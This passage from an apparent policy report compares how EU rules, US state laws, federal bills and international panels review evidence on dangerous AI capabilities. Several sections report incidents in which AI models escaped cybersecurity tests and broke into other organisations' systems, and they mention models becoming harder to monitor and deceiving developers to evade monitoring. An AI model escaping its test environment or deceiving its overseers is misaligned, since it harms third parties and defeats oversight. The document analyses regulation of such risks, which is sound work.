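The Code's testing standards cover many of the faults a reviewer would look for, including small samples, leaked questions, weak elicitation and graders who know which answers came from which group. The Code also gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations, while some outside testers say they now get only a few days.

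For each relevant test, developers must send the AI Office at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five is too few to reliably find an occasional fault. If a software bug spoiled 10% of the runs, five random samples would have only a 41% chance of including one of them, and the office would need 29 samples to raise the chance to 95%. The office can ask for more samples, but it has to realize that it needs them.

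The Code's nearest equivalent to a certainty rating is a safety margin. Developers define levels of risk, mainly by capability, and must include a margin to allow for weak elicitation, errors in similar past assessments and improvements after the test. The Code does not set the size of the margin. Suppose a risk level starts where 30% of novices complete an attack, and 22% do so in a test. The model stays below the level with a margin of five percentage points, but not with a margin of ten.

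All of this goes into a Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on sale. Developers generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months and list what changed, as in a living review. They must also keep a record of their main decisions, so the office could ask how they searched the literature.

Outside reviewers see much less, because developers publish only a summary of the report, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Code does limit selective publication in one respect, since developers must give some independent evaluators free access to models on the market and generally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

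The AI Office also has to accept much of the report without verifying it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter calling for the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' own declarations, since the most demanding duties depend on them. The Commission has started building this capacity through outside contractors. The EU's cybersecurity agency was also testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Public tools like the Systemic Risk Index offer another rough check.

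### The scientific panel

The European Commission appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel on 1 June 2026, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They advise the AI Office on risks, on methods for testing models and on which models the strictest rules should cover. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's procedures.

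Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. During a term, they may not work for an AI developer or hold a contract with one that could affect their independence. They publish their interests, and past work for a developer does not automatically disqualify them. Samwald, Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who helped lead the drafting of the Code, are members. They know the rules well, but they may have to advise on whether the rules they helped write are working.

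At least four-fifths of the panel's members must be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of these countries gets between one and three places if suitable candidates apply. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) doubted that every small country had an expert on the most advanced models and warned against another panel of generalists. The Commission's list of members includes eleven people from outside these countries, out of a possible twelve.

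### Qualified alerts

The panel's strongest power is to issue a qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, which reproduces that part of the Act, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

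"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of evidence, which is sensible because an alert can only start an inquiry. A panel that waited for high certainty would rarely issue an alert. The word "concrete" is more restrictive, since the panel has to identify a specific risk from a specific model and can't issue an alert about frontier AI in general.

An alert must include a contact at the developer, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The panel does not have to search for contrary evidence, appraise the studies it cites or rate their certainty.

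A majority of all members must approve the alert, which means 31 votes on a full panel. Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to investigate or close it. The office can ask for more information at any time before it decides, so a dispute about missing evidence could delay the decision well beyond two weeks.

No qualified alert had become public by early December 2026. The panel's page, which the Commission updated on 5 November, mentions none. The panel must publish its opinions and recommendations, except for confidential material. The regulation does not specifically mention publishing alerts, so the panel could have issued one confidentially.

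The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, a year before the Commission gained its full powers to enforce them. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts in the meantime. But the panel did not exist until June 2026, so it could have issued alerts only in the last two months of that period.

### Company records and hearings

The panel can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. The rapporteur, a panel member whom the Commission has appointed as lead author for a task, makes the request and needs the support of at least a third of the panel (20 people). The rapporteur must show that the task can't be done without the documents and that the request covers no more than necessary. The AI Office has two weeks to accept or refuse.

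These conditions protect trade secrets, but they are hard to reconcile with a systematic review. To detect selective reporting, reviewers need a list of every relevant test, including tests they have no specific reason to think exist. A developer could call that request excessive. The rapporteur could start by requesting only a list of tests and their dates, then ask for the transcripts of a few.

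Only the rapporteur and the other members assigned to the task, normally two, may see the records. If they used those records to prepare an alert, the other 57 members would apparently have to rely on their summary when voting. Those members could judge the summary much better if it included a written appraisal of each test.

The panel can also gather evidence by holding hearings with interested groups. Three members can request a hearing, and the chair may then ask the panel's secretariat to organise it. The regulation does not require hearings to be public, but the Commission must publish the list of participants and the hearing's conclusions. The regulation has no rule for choosing witnesses, so the panel could easily hear mostly from companies that can afford to send someone.

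### The Commission's powers in use

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order developers to fix problems and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It does not need an alert from the panel first. Mondaq reports that, besides sending developers the safety questions in late August, the office wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

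The first major test of these powers involves OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, both companies disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials said both companies had briefed them before the news became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office later decided the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

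The Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how each company had changed its safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents is especially useful because companies can leave incidents out of voluntary reports. The Code also requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes that both companies have signed it.

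The Commission received OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds a breach of the Act, it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

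The companies may dispute whether the Act applies, because it exempts some research and development. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

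When the Act starts to apply to a model will affect which evidence the Commission can obtain. Developers' most capable models are often unreleased, and tests of them can give the earliest warning of a new capability. If the Act applies only from release, the Commission may have to rely on developers to volunteer those results. If it applies only once a model escapes, the Commission can demand records only after something has gone wrong. The Code provides for tests throughout development, but a developer that disputes that the Act applies before release might refuse to hand over the results until then.

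### An invented case

Suppose university researchers publish a preprint in March 2027 about a leading model sold in the EU. They gave 60 randomly chosen students access to the model, while another 60 had only a search engine and public hacking tools. Within two days, 18 students with the model and 6 without it took control of a test company's server. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 34.

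The developer's Model Report describes a smaller experiment. Four of 20 people succeeded with the model and three of 20 without it, and the developer concluded that the model had no significant effect.

The table follows the preprint through the EU system. At every step, someone has to choose a method that the rules leave open.

| Step | What the rules settle | What someone must still choose |
|---|---|---|
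| The developer looks for new evidence | Signatories monitor their models after release | Where to search, how often, and who screens the results |
| The developer reconsiders its Model Report | It must update the report if its case for safety is "materially undermined" | How to appraise the preprint, and how much contrary evidence is material |
| Panel members propose an alert | They may start on their own initiative | The exact question, and whether to search for other studies |
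| A rapporteur asks for company records | 20 supporters, then two weeks for the AI Office | Which tests to request, and how to check that the list is complete |
| The panel holds a hearing | Three members may request one | Whom to invite, and how to weigh testimony against experiments |
| The panel votes | 31 votes and "reason to suspect" | How to combine the results, and what certainty is enough |
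| The AI Office responds | Two weeks from a complete alert | Whether to rely on the panel's appraisal, and which tests to repeat |

The choice of synthesis method could decide the vote. The developer's experiment was too small to be reassuring, because its interval, from about −18 to 28 points, includes the 20 points in the preprint. If members pool the two experiments, assuming that both measure the same effect, the estimate is about 16 points, with an interval from 4 to 28. If they instead count statistically significant results, they will see one study for an effect and one against, and may decide to wait.

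Members could also agree about the evidence but disagree about whether it meets the legal test. They might have moderate certainty that the model helps novices with this exercise, but very low certainty that it will lead to more attacks on European companies, because companies have defenders and can call the police. The Act does not specify how certain the panel must be about each step between a test and a "concrete identifiable risk". In this case an alert would be reasonable, because the harm could be serious and the AI Office would only be deciding whether to investigate.

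The panel must also decide whether to wait for the developer's records. The whole process would take 12 weeks if members need two weeks to agree on a question and find 20 supporters, the AI Office takes two weeks to approve the request, the developer takes four weeks to reply, appraisal and a vote take two weeks, and the AI Office takes two weeks to process the alert. At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks that AI models can complete would grow by about 70% in that time.

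If the panel relies on public evidence, it can skip the request and finish in about six weeks. The AI Office can then demand the records under its own powers. This order is usually better because the panel needs only a reason to suspect a risk. The panel should still appraise the preprint and quickly search for contrary studies, or the office will use its limited staff time on weak experiments.

The panel could make most of these choices without a new law. It can adopt more detailed procedures for alerts by a simple majority, provided the secretariat proposes and agrees to them. The panel's rules are public, and it must review them at least every two years. The rules could require the panel to state the question and search date in every alert, appraise each study, describe the contrary evidence and rate the certainty of each claim.

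Developers' literature reviews need a similar standard. The scientific panel's tasks include helping to develop tools and templates (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). It could help the AI Office write a short template for Measure 3.1, in which developers would list the sources they searched, the date of the search, the studies they found and their reasons for rejecting any. Signatories would not have to use it, but those that declined would find it harder to argue that their searches were appropriate.

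## American laws and bills, and international expert panels

California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, but neither law creates anything like the EU's scientific panel. Both states mostly require developers to publish evidence, and each requires one agency to review some of it once a year. The main bills in Congress would have someone test models or check developers' safeguards. The table shows who must review evidence under each measure, on what question, from which sources, how often, and with what effect.

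| Measure | Who | Question | Sources | How often | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California law) | Department of Technology | Which models and developers should the law cover? | "Recent evidence", other governments' thresholds, comments from interested groups | Yearly, first by 1 January 2027 | Recommendations to the legislature |
| RAISE Act (New York law) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | What has happened that bears on frontier safety, and should the law change? | Incident reports and anything else the office finds relevant | Yearly from 1 January 2028 | Report to state leaders; the office can also make rules |
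| S.2938 (bill) | Energy Department | How likely are advanced models to cause listed incidents, and how should Congress respond? | The department's own testing programme | Plan within 360 days, then yearly | Recommendations to Congress |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Private verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department | Are the largest developers' safeguards adequate? | Developers' safety frameworks, practices and risk monitoring | Separate compliance audits are yearly | Corrective action; the revised version lets the government block dangerous models |
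| MONITOR Act (bill) | Private verification organisations and a Commerce regulator | Should a model be released? | Evaluations of that model | Before release | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Does a model meet federal safety standards? | The evaluators' tests | Before internal or external use | The Commerce Secretary can block release |
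| June 2026 executive order | Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security | Which models need assessing, and what can they do? | Classified tests of models that developers volunteer | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Participation is formally voluntary |

None of the bills has become law. On 4 December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals. SAFE AI is still a discussion draft. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

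### California's narrow question

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the state's Department of Technology to "assess recent evidence and developments" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must also recommend whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). A frontier model is currently one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and a large frontier developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million.

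The department must consider thresholds used elsewhere, comments from interested groups, and whether developers can tell in advance that the law applies to them. It does not have to search the literature in any particular way, appraise studies, or say whether any model can do anything dangerous.

To answer the question seriously, the department would still need some evidence about capabilities. The legislature wrote that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks, so the department should find out what models trained with less than 10²⁶ calculations can do before it recommends a threshold. A small review of this would be useful, and the law gives the department enough freedom to do it properly.

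The rest of SB 53 mainly requires large developers to disclose evidence. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, summarise their risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. But according to a California State Assembly analysis, the law prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures, so a reviewer who collects five developers' reports may find five different methods.

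Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, explain that a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it fails to follow its own framework. The threat of a fine gives reviewers some reason to believe that a promised test took place, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose model trained on broad data. Developers therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by saying that a rival's chatbot gives it too. The definition compares a model with something close to a world without modern AI, which is the safest baseline for a review.

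The exclusion makes less sense when a model helps by finding and organising public facts. In the computer-based biology trial, novices with AI did much better than novices who could search the internet, although much of the information they needed was probably online. A developer could argue that the risk doesn't count because each fact was public. Reviewers should compare what people achieve with and without the model, though the exclusion doesn't require this.

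### Incidents that may go unreported

Starting on 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The first summary could leave out the best-known incidents of 2026.

OpenAI's models escaped a test in July and broke into Hugging Face's systems, but a break-in like this is probably not a critical incident under SB 53. Loss of control over a model and theft of its weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury, and no injuries were reported in this case. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines such a risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without injuring anyone, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

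The office must combine and anonymise the information in the reports it receives before publishing it. If a published summary lists six incidents, readers may be unable to tell whether they involved six models or one badly configured test. Developers also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. These summaries are often the earliest evidence of a new capability, but they are exempt from California's public records law.

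Federal bills treat incidents differently. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, counts any loss of control over a frontier model as an incident, whether or not someone is hurt. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, covers only incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach, which preceded the bill by days, began inside a test, so the bill might not cover it.

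*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's study of how to implement SB 53, describes the law as a response to the evidence dilemma because it generates evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose their reasoning, and the state checks their claims. Singer and colleagues say California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to strengthen its supply of evaluators. They also identify early choices that will shape the evidence for years, such as how much detail the state expects in frameworks and how officials sort incident reports.

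The study also shows how few people work on these questions. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. One of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

Governor Newsom's expert group proposed stronger rules on 18 November 2026. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the rules would require independent testing during training, development and deployment. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, and the state would license auditors. The group also suggested that officials consider assigning auditors to companies. A METR employee had told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure"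 to stay on good terms with the developers that hire them. Assigning auditors would remove at least some of that pressure. Legislators cannot introduce bills to enact these recommendations until they return on 7 December.

### New York's broader report

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Much of the act copies SB 53, including its definition of a critical incident, but developers have only 72 hours to report one.

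The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a new office to produce a yearly report on incidents, relevant developments, recommended changes to the law, and any other information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The report has a wider scope than anything in California's law. The office could use it to publish a proper review of what models can do, though the law would also allow it to publish only a few pages of news.

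Two other provisions would help an office that wanted to do the review well. The office can require developers to report more than the law specifies if this serves safety and transparency, so it could try to require a list of every dangerous-capability test that a developer ran. This would help a reviewer detect selective publication. Large developers must also share the cost of administering the law. The narrow review was estimated earlier to cost £240,000, a small sum to split among companies that each earn more than $500 million a year.

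The main drawback is the timing. The first report isn't due until 2028, a year after the law takes effect.

### A federal testing programme

S.2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have the federal government gather its own evidence. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. The Energy Department would have 90 days from enactment to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request, or be fined at least $1 million a day.

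According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the department would offer standardised and classified tests and use attack methods at least as strong as those it expects in the real world. It would also arrange outside assessments and blind evaluations where feasible. These provisions address weak elicitation and dependence on developers more directly than either state law does.

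Within 360 days of enactment, the department would send Congress a plan for regulating advanced AI. The plan would analyse the test results, including any signs that models can replicate themselves, deceive people or automate AI research, and would recommend standards or licences. The department would update it at least once a year until the programme ended after seven years.

The plan would have a serious gap, because the bill requires the department to draw on its own programme but does not mention searching for other research. The department could produce excellent test scores without ever considering the trials of novices.

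The schedule is also tight. If the programme took the full 90 days to open, it would have 270 days to test models, analyse the results and write the plan. At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow more than fivefold in that time. The yearly updates would help, but the department could change the 10²⁶ threshold only if Congress passed a resolution approving the new definition.

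S.2938 would create strong testing powers, but it would not stop a developer from releasing a model that failed every test. It would ban release only if the developer had not taken part in the testing or had not supplied the information requested. If a developer released a model that tested badly, Congress would have to decide what to do. The bill is therefore a good example of a rule that produces evidence, but it would be a poor safeguard against a model that is already dangerous.

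### Checks before release

The three proposals that Hashim and colleagues compared would connect evidence to decisions more directly. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the version introduced in July, relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government would license to check developers' safeguards. An applicant for a licence would have to explain which tests and methods it will use and how it will keep them current, and the government would have to revoke the licence if technology made those methods obsolete. Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks would advise on granting and revoking licences. These experts would need to know the evidence on their subject well, but the bill does not require them to publish a review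 of it.

The July version also defines how much risk is acceptable. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and a 10% chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes, even if a $100 million safeguard would halve the risk and save an expected $5 billion. A better test would be whether each further safeguard is worth its cost.

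Under the July version, an official would also review the computing, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years and decide whether to raise them. The official could not lower them by regulation, even if a review showed that smaller models had become dangerous.

The advocacy group ARI objected that the bill would override state laws immediately, while a market of verification organisations would take years to develop. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill would have federalised the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. State agencies might then have lost many of the reports they are supposed to review. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, outlined in November, would keep state laws that give people more protection.

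The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would create a full licensing system that also uses independent verification organisations. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, which would give it a reason to supply evidence quickly. Under S.2938, by contrast, a developer can release its model while Congress considers the evidence, so it benefits from delay.

The SAFE AI Act relies less on private evaluators. Government staff would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone, including the company's own employees, used them. They could see dangerous capabilities months before the public did. Rep. Sara Jacobs says in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that Americans' safety should never depend "on a company's promise". Hashim and colleagues consider the act the strongest of the three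 proposals, and it is the only one with formal support from both parties.

Their main criticism is that most of the bill's measures would start 18 months after enactment. At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks that models can complete could double five times before the tests began, a 32-fold increase. Emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but officials might have to use them without results from the tests meant to inform those decisions.

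As Hashim and colleagues describe them, all three proposals focus on assessing an individual model or developer. This is natural for a licensing system, but a single test can miss a capability. When a model does not show a capability in a test, the evaluator should also know whether better tools have changed similar results elsewhere, whether criminals are already using comparable models, and what trials with people have found. A regulator could collect this evidence once for all its evaluators, who would then only need to update it for each model.

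### The June 2026 order

The executive branch has begun to assess models without waiting for Congress. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for review. The review could begin up to 30 days before a developer gave the model to trusted partners (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The order also required several departments to develop a classified process for identifying and testing the models that need attention.

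The same month, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider. Outsiders had difficulty judging either decision because there was no settled process for reviewing evidence.

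The details of the voluntary process have stayed largely private. The White House sent developers a draft framework in July, but nobody had published it by the end of the month, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In November 2026, The Information reported that the government was still withholding information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

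Some test questions need to stay secret, but the government could still publish which kinds of risk it tests for, how much time evaluators get, what result would cause concern and how many models it has assessed. Without these details, other reviewers cannot treat a model's release as evidence that it passed, because they don't know what passing means or whether the government tested the model at all.

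Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. If the auditors' reports stay as private as the framework, they will add little to the public evidence.

### How close these measures come to a required review

SB 53, the RAISE Act and S.2938 do not expressly require a systematic review of evidence on dangerous capabilities. The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals focus on assessing particular models and developers. Several measures contain some of the elements that a required review would need.

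| Measure | What it contributes | What it lacks as a review |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | An explicit duty to assess evidence every year | A question about capabilities |
| RAISE Act | A broad yearly report, rulemaking power and money from developers | Any duty to search for or appraise studies |
| S.2938 | Compulsory access to models and yearly analysis of test results | Evidence from outside the programme |
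| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (bill) | Continuous attention to one dangerous capability | A published method, at least in its sponsors' summary |

The last of these bills is narrower than the others but would give the government a better question to study. The Office of Rep. Whitesides says the bill would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main federal testing body, to monitor how far AI systems can research and develop their successors. An agency with one capability to follow could write a precise question, set triggers for updates and compare each year's answer with the last.

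New York could come closest to a required review without passing a new law. Its office could choose two or three capabilities for the 2028 report, publish a protocol in 2027, and use its rulemaking power to ask developers for lists of tests. However, the RAISE Act would not require the next head of the office to continue, so legislators would have to pass a law to make the review a lasting duty.

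Legislators might reasonably prefer to spend the money on testing. New tests can be run on the model now awaiting release, while much of the published literature concerns models that few people still use. This is a good argument against reviewing the evidence on every capability before every release. It is a weaker argument against reviewing trials with human participants, which take months and which no agency could repeat for each new model. A review can at least establish what those trials found and how far a new model has advanced beyond the models they tested.

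A more practical objection is that many governments would review the same studies. California, New York, Illinois, the federal government and the EU would compete for the same few specialists in biology and cybersecurity. They might also reach different conclusions only because they searched for studies on different dates. One shared review, which each government could apply to its own rules, would waste less of the specialists' time. Two international panels already produce something similar.

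### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the AI safety summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, independent researchers write it, and more than 100 experts contribute. More than 30 countries and several international organisations nominate members of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. The writers control the content, so governments cannot remove findings they dislike.

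This separation gives the report more independence than a text that governments must approve line by line. But its writers are not selected through an open competition with published scores, and a different chair could reasonably choose people with different views. Broad review by outside experts reduces the danger that one group's opinions dominate, but does not remove it, because reviewers mostly react to what is already in the draft.

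The writers choose sources by judgment, within general standards. According to the 2025 edition, a high-quality source should make an original contribution, engage with earlier research, discuss objections, explain its methods and their limitations, and have influenced the scientific community. The writers also accept work that has not been peer reviewed, because doing so is essential in this field. In the 2025 reference list, they marked work from AI companies with an asterisk so readers could see where a claim depends on a developer.

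Influence is a questionable standard for evidence on dangerous capabilities. Surprising positive results tend to attract more attention than careful null results, and a trial published last month has had little time to become influential. The other standards are sensible, but two writers could apply them to the same preprint and disagree. The safety report does not publish its search terms or a list of studies that nearly qualified, as a systematic review would, so outsiders can't tell whether the writers rejected a missing study or never saw it.

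The report explains uncertainty in prose, describing where experts disagree and where evidence is missing. This suits questions with few comparable studies. Unlike GRADE, the report does not rate the certainty of each finding on a fixed scale. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, also rates its confidence in findings, and it uses fixed terms for probability, so that "likely" means a chance of at least 66%. Without such a scale, two cautious sentences may look alike even though one is based on a large trial and the other on a developer's brief summary.

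Bengio and colleagues have kept up better with the pace of AI development. In October 2025 they issued an update on capabilities and their implications for risk, and in November another on safeguards and risk management. These resemble updates to a living review, but they do not repeat a fixed search or reassess each conclusion. An unchanged passage in the main report could therefore mean either that the evidence is stable or that nobody has rechecked it.

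The report is best understood as a careful narrative review with unusually wide expert scrutiny. A regulator can use it to decide which dangers deserve a closer look and find many of the main studies, but should not treat it as a complete search on a specific question, such as whether AI helps trained scientists in a laboratory. Such questions would need a separate team and a protocol for each one. The writers could commission a few reviews of this kind on the most disputed claims and cite the results in the next edition.

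### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, UN staff cannot serve, and members must disclose conflicts of interest. The Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026 over the objections of the United States, which is home to most of the leading developers.

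These rules make the panel more broadly representative than the safety report's writing team, and governments outside the main AI powers may find the panel's conclusions easier to trust. The rules do not guarantee that enough members can recognise weak elicitation in a hacking test or a faulty comparison in a virology trial. The panel would need specialist help for that work, as the EU's panel does.

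The General Assembly asked the panel for an annual report summarizing existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military. It planned for governments to discuss the first report at a meeting in Geneva in July 2026 and the next in New York in 2027. The reports are supposed to be relevant to policy without telling governments what to do.

The panel's founding resolution leaves most of the scientific method to its members. The two panels compare as follows on the stages of a systematic review.

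| Stage | International AI Safety Report | UN panel's founding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Broad: capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Broader: opportunities, risks and impacts of AI |
| Choice of authors | Independent writers under a chair, with advisers nominated by governments | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly |
| Search and selection | General standards for sources, applied by judgment | Existing research, with no set search or inclusion rules |
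| Appraisal and certainty | Limitations and disagreements described in prose | No set method or scale |
| Updates | A full edition about once a year, with interim updates | One summary report a year |

The UN panel's broad mandate is a bigger obstacle than its lack of a fixed method. It may have to cover jobs, education, discrimination, health care and catastrophic risk in one summary, and a systematic review of any one of these could fill that summary. The panel could still adopt a certainty scale and publish how it searched for evidence on its most important findings. These changes would let national regulators judge which conclusions they can use.

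### Why neither panel can bind a government

No treaty requires any country to follow the *International AI Safety Report*. Its backers asked for a summary of the science, and it does not recommend particular policies. The UN panel has a formal mandate from the General Assembly, but only to inform governments. Neither the report nor the panel has the power to demand a developer's records, suspend a model or require a regulator to respond to its findings.

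That is partly why governments have been willing to support these panels. Countries that disagree about regulation can still accept a description of the evidence, and scientists are under less pressure to soften a finding when it has no automatic consequence. The drawback is that a government can praise a report and do nothing, or ignore it altogether. A panel that depends on voluntary cooperation also has no way to obtain the company data it lacks.

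National law can attach legal consequences to an outside panel's findings, as California did when it listed glyphosate as a carcinogen because of IARC's classification. An AI law could require the regulator to respond in writing within 60 days whenever either panel reported a new dangerous capability. The regulator could disagree but would have to give reasons. An automatic restriction would be harder to justify, because neither panel has to search for and appraise evidence by fixed rules, and a company could fairly object to losing a product over a study that a panel's writers happened to notice.
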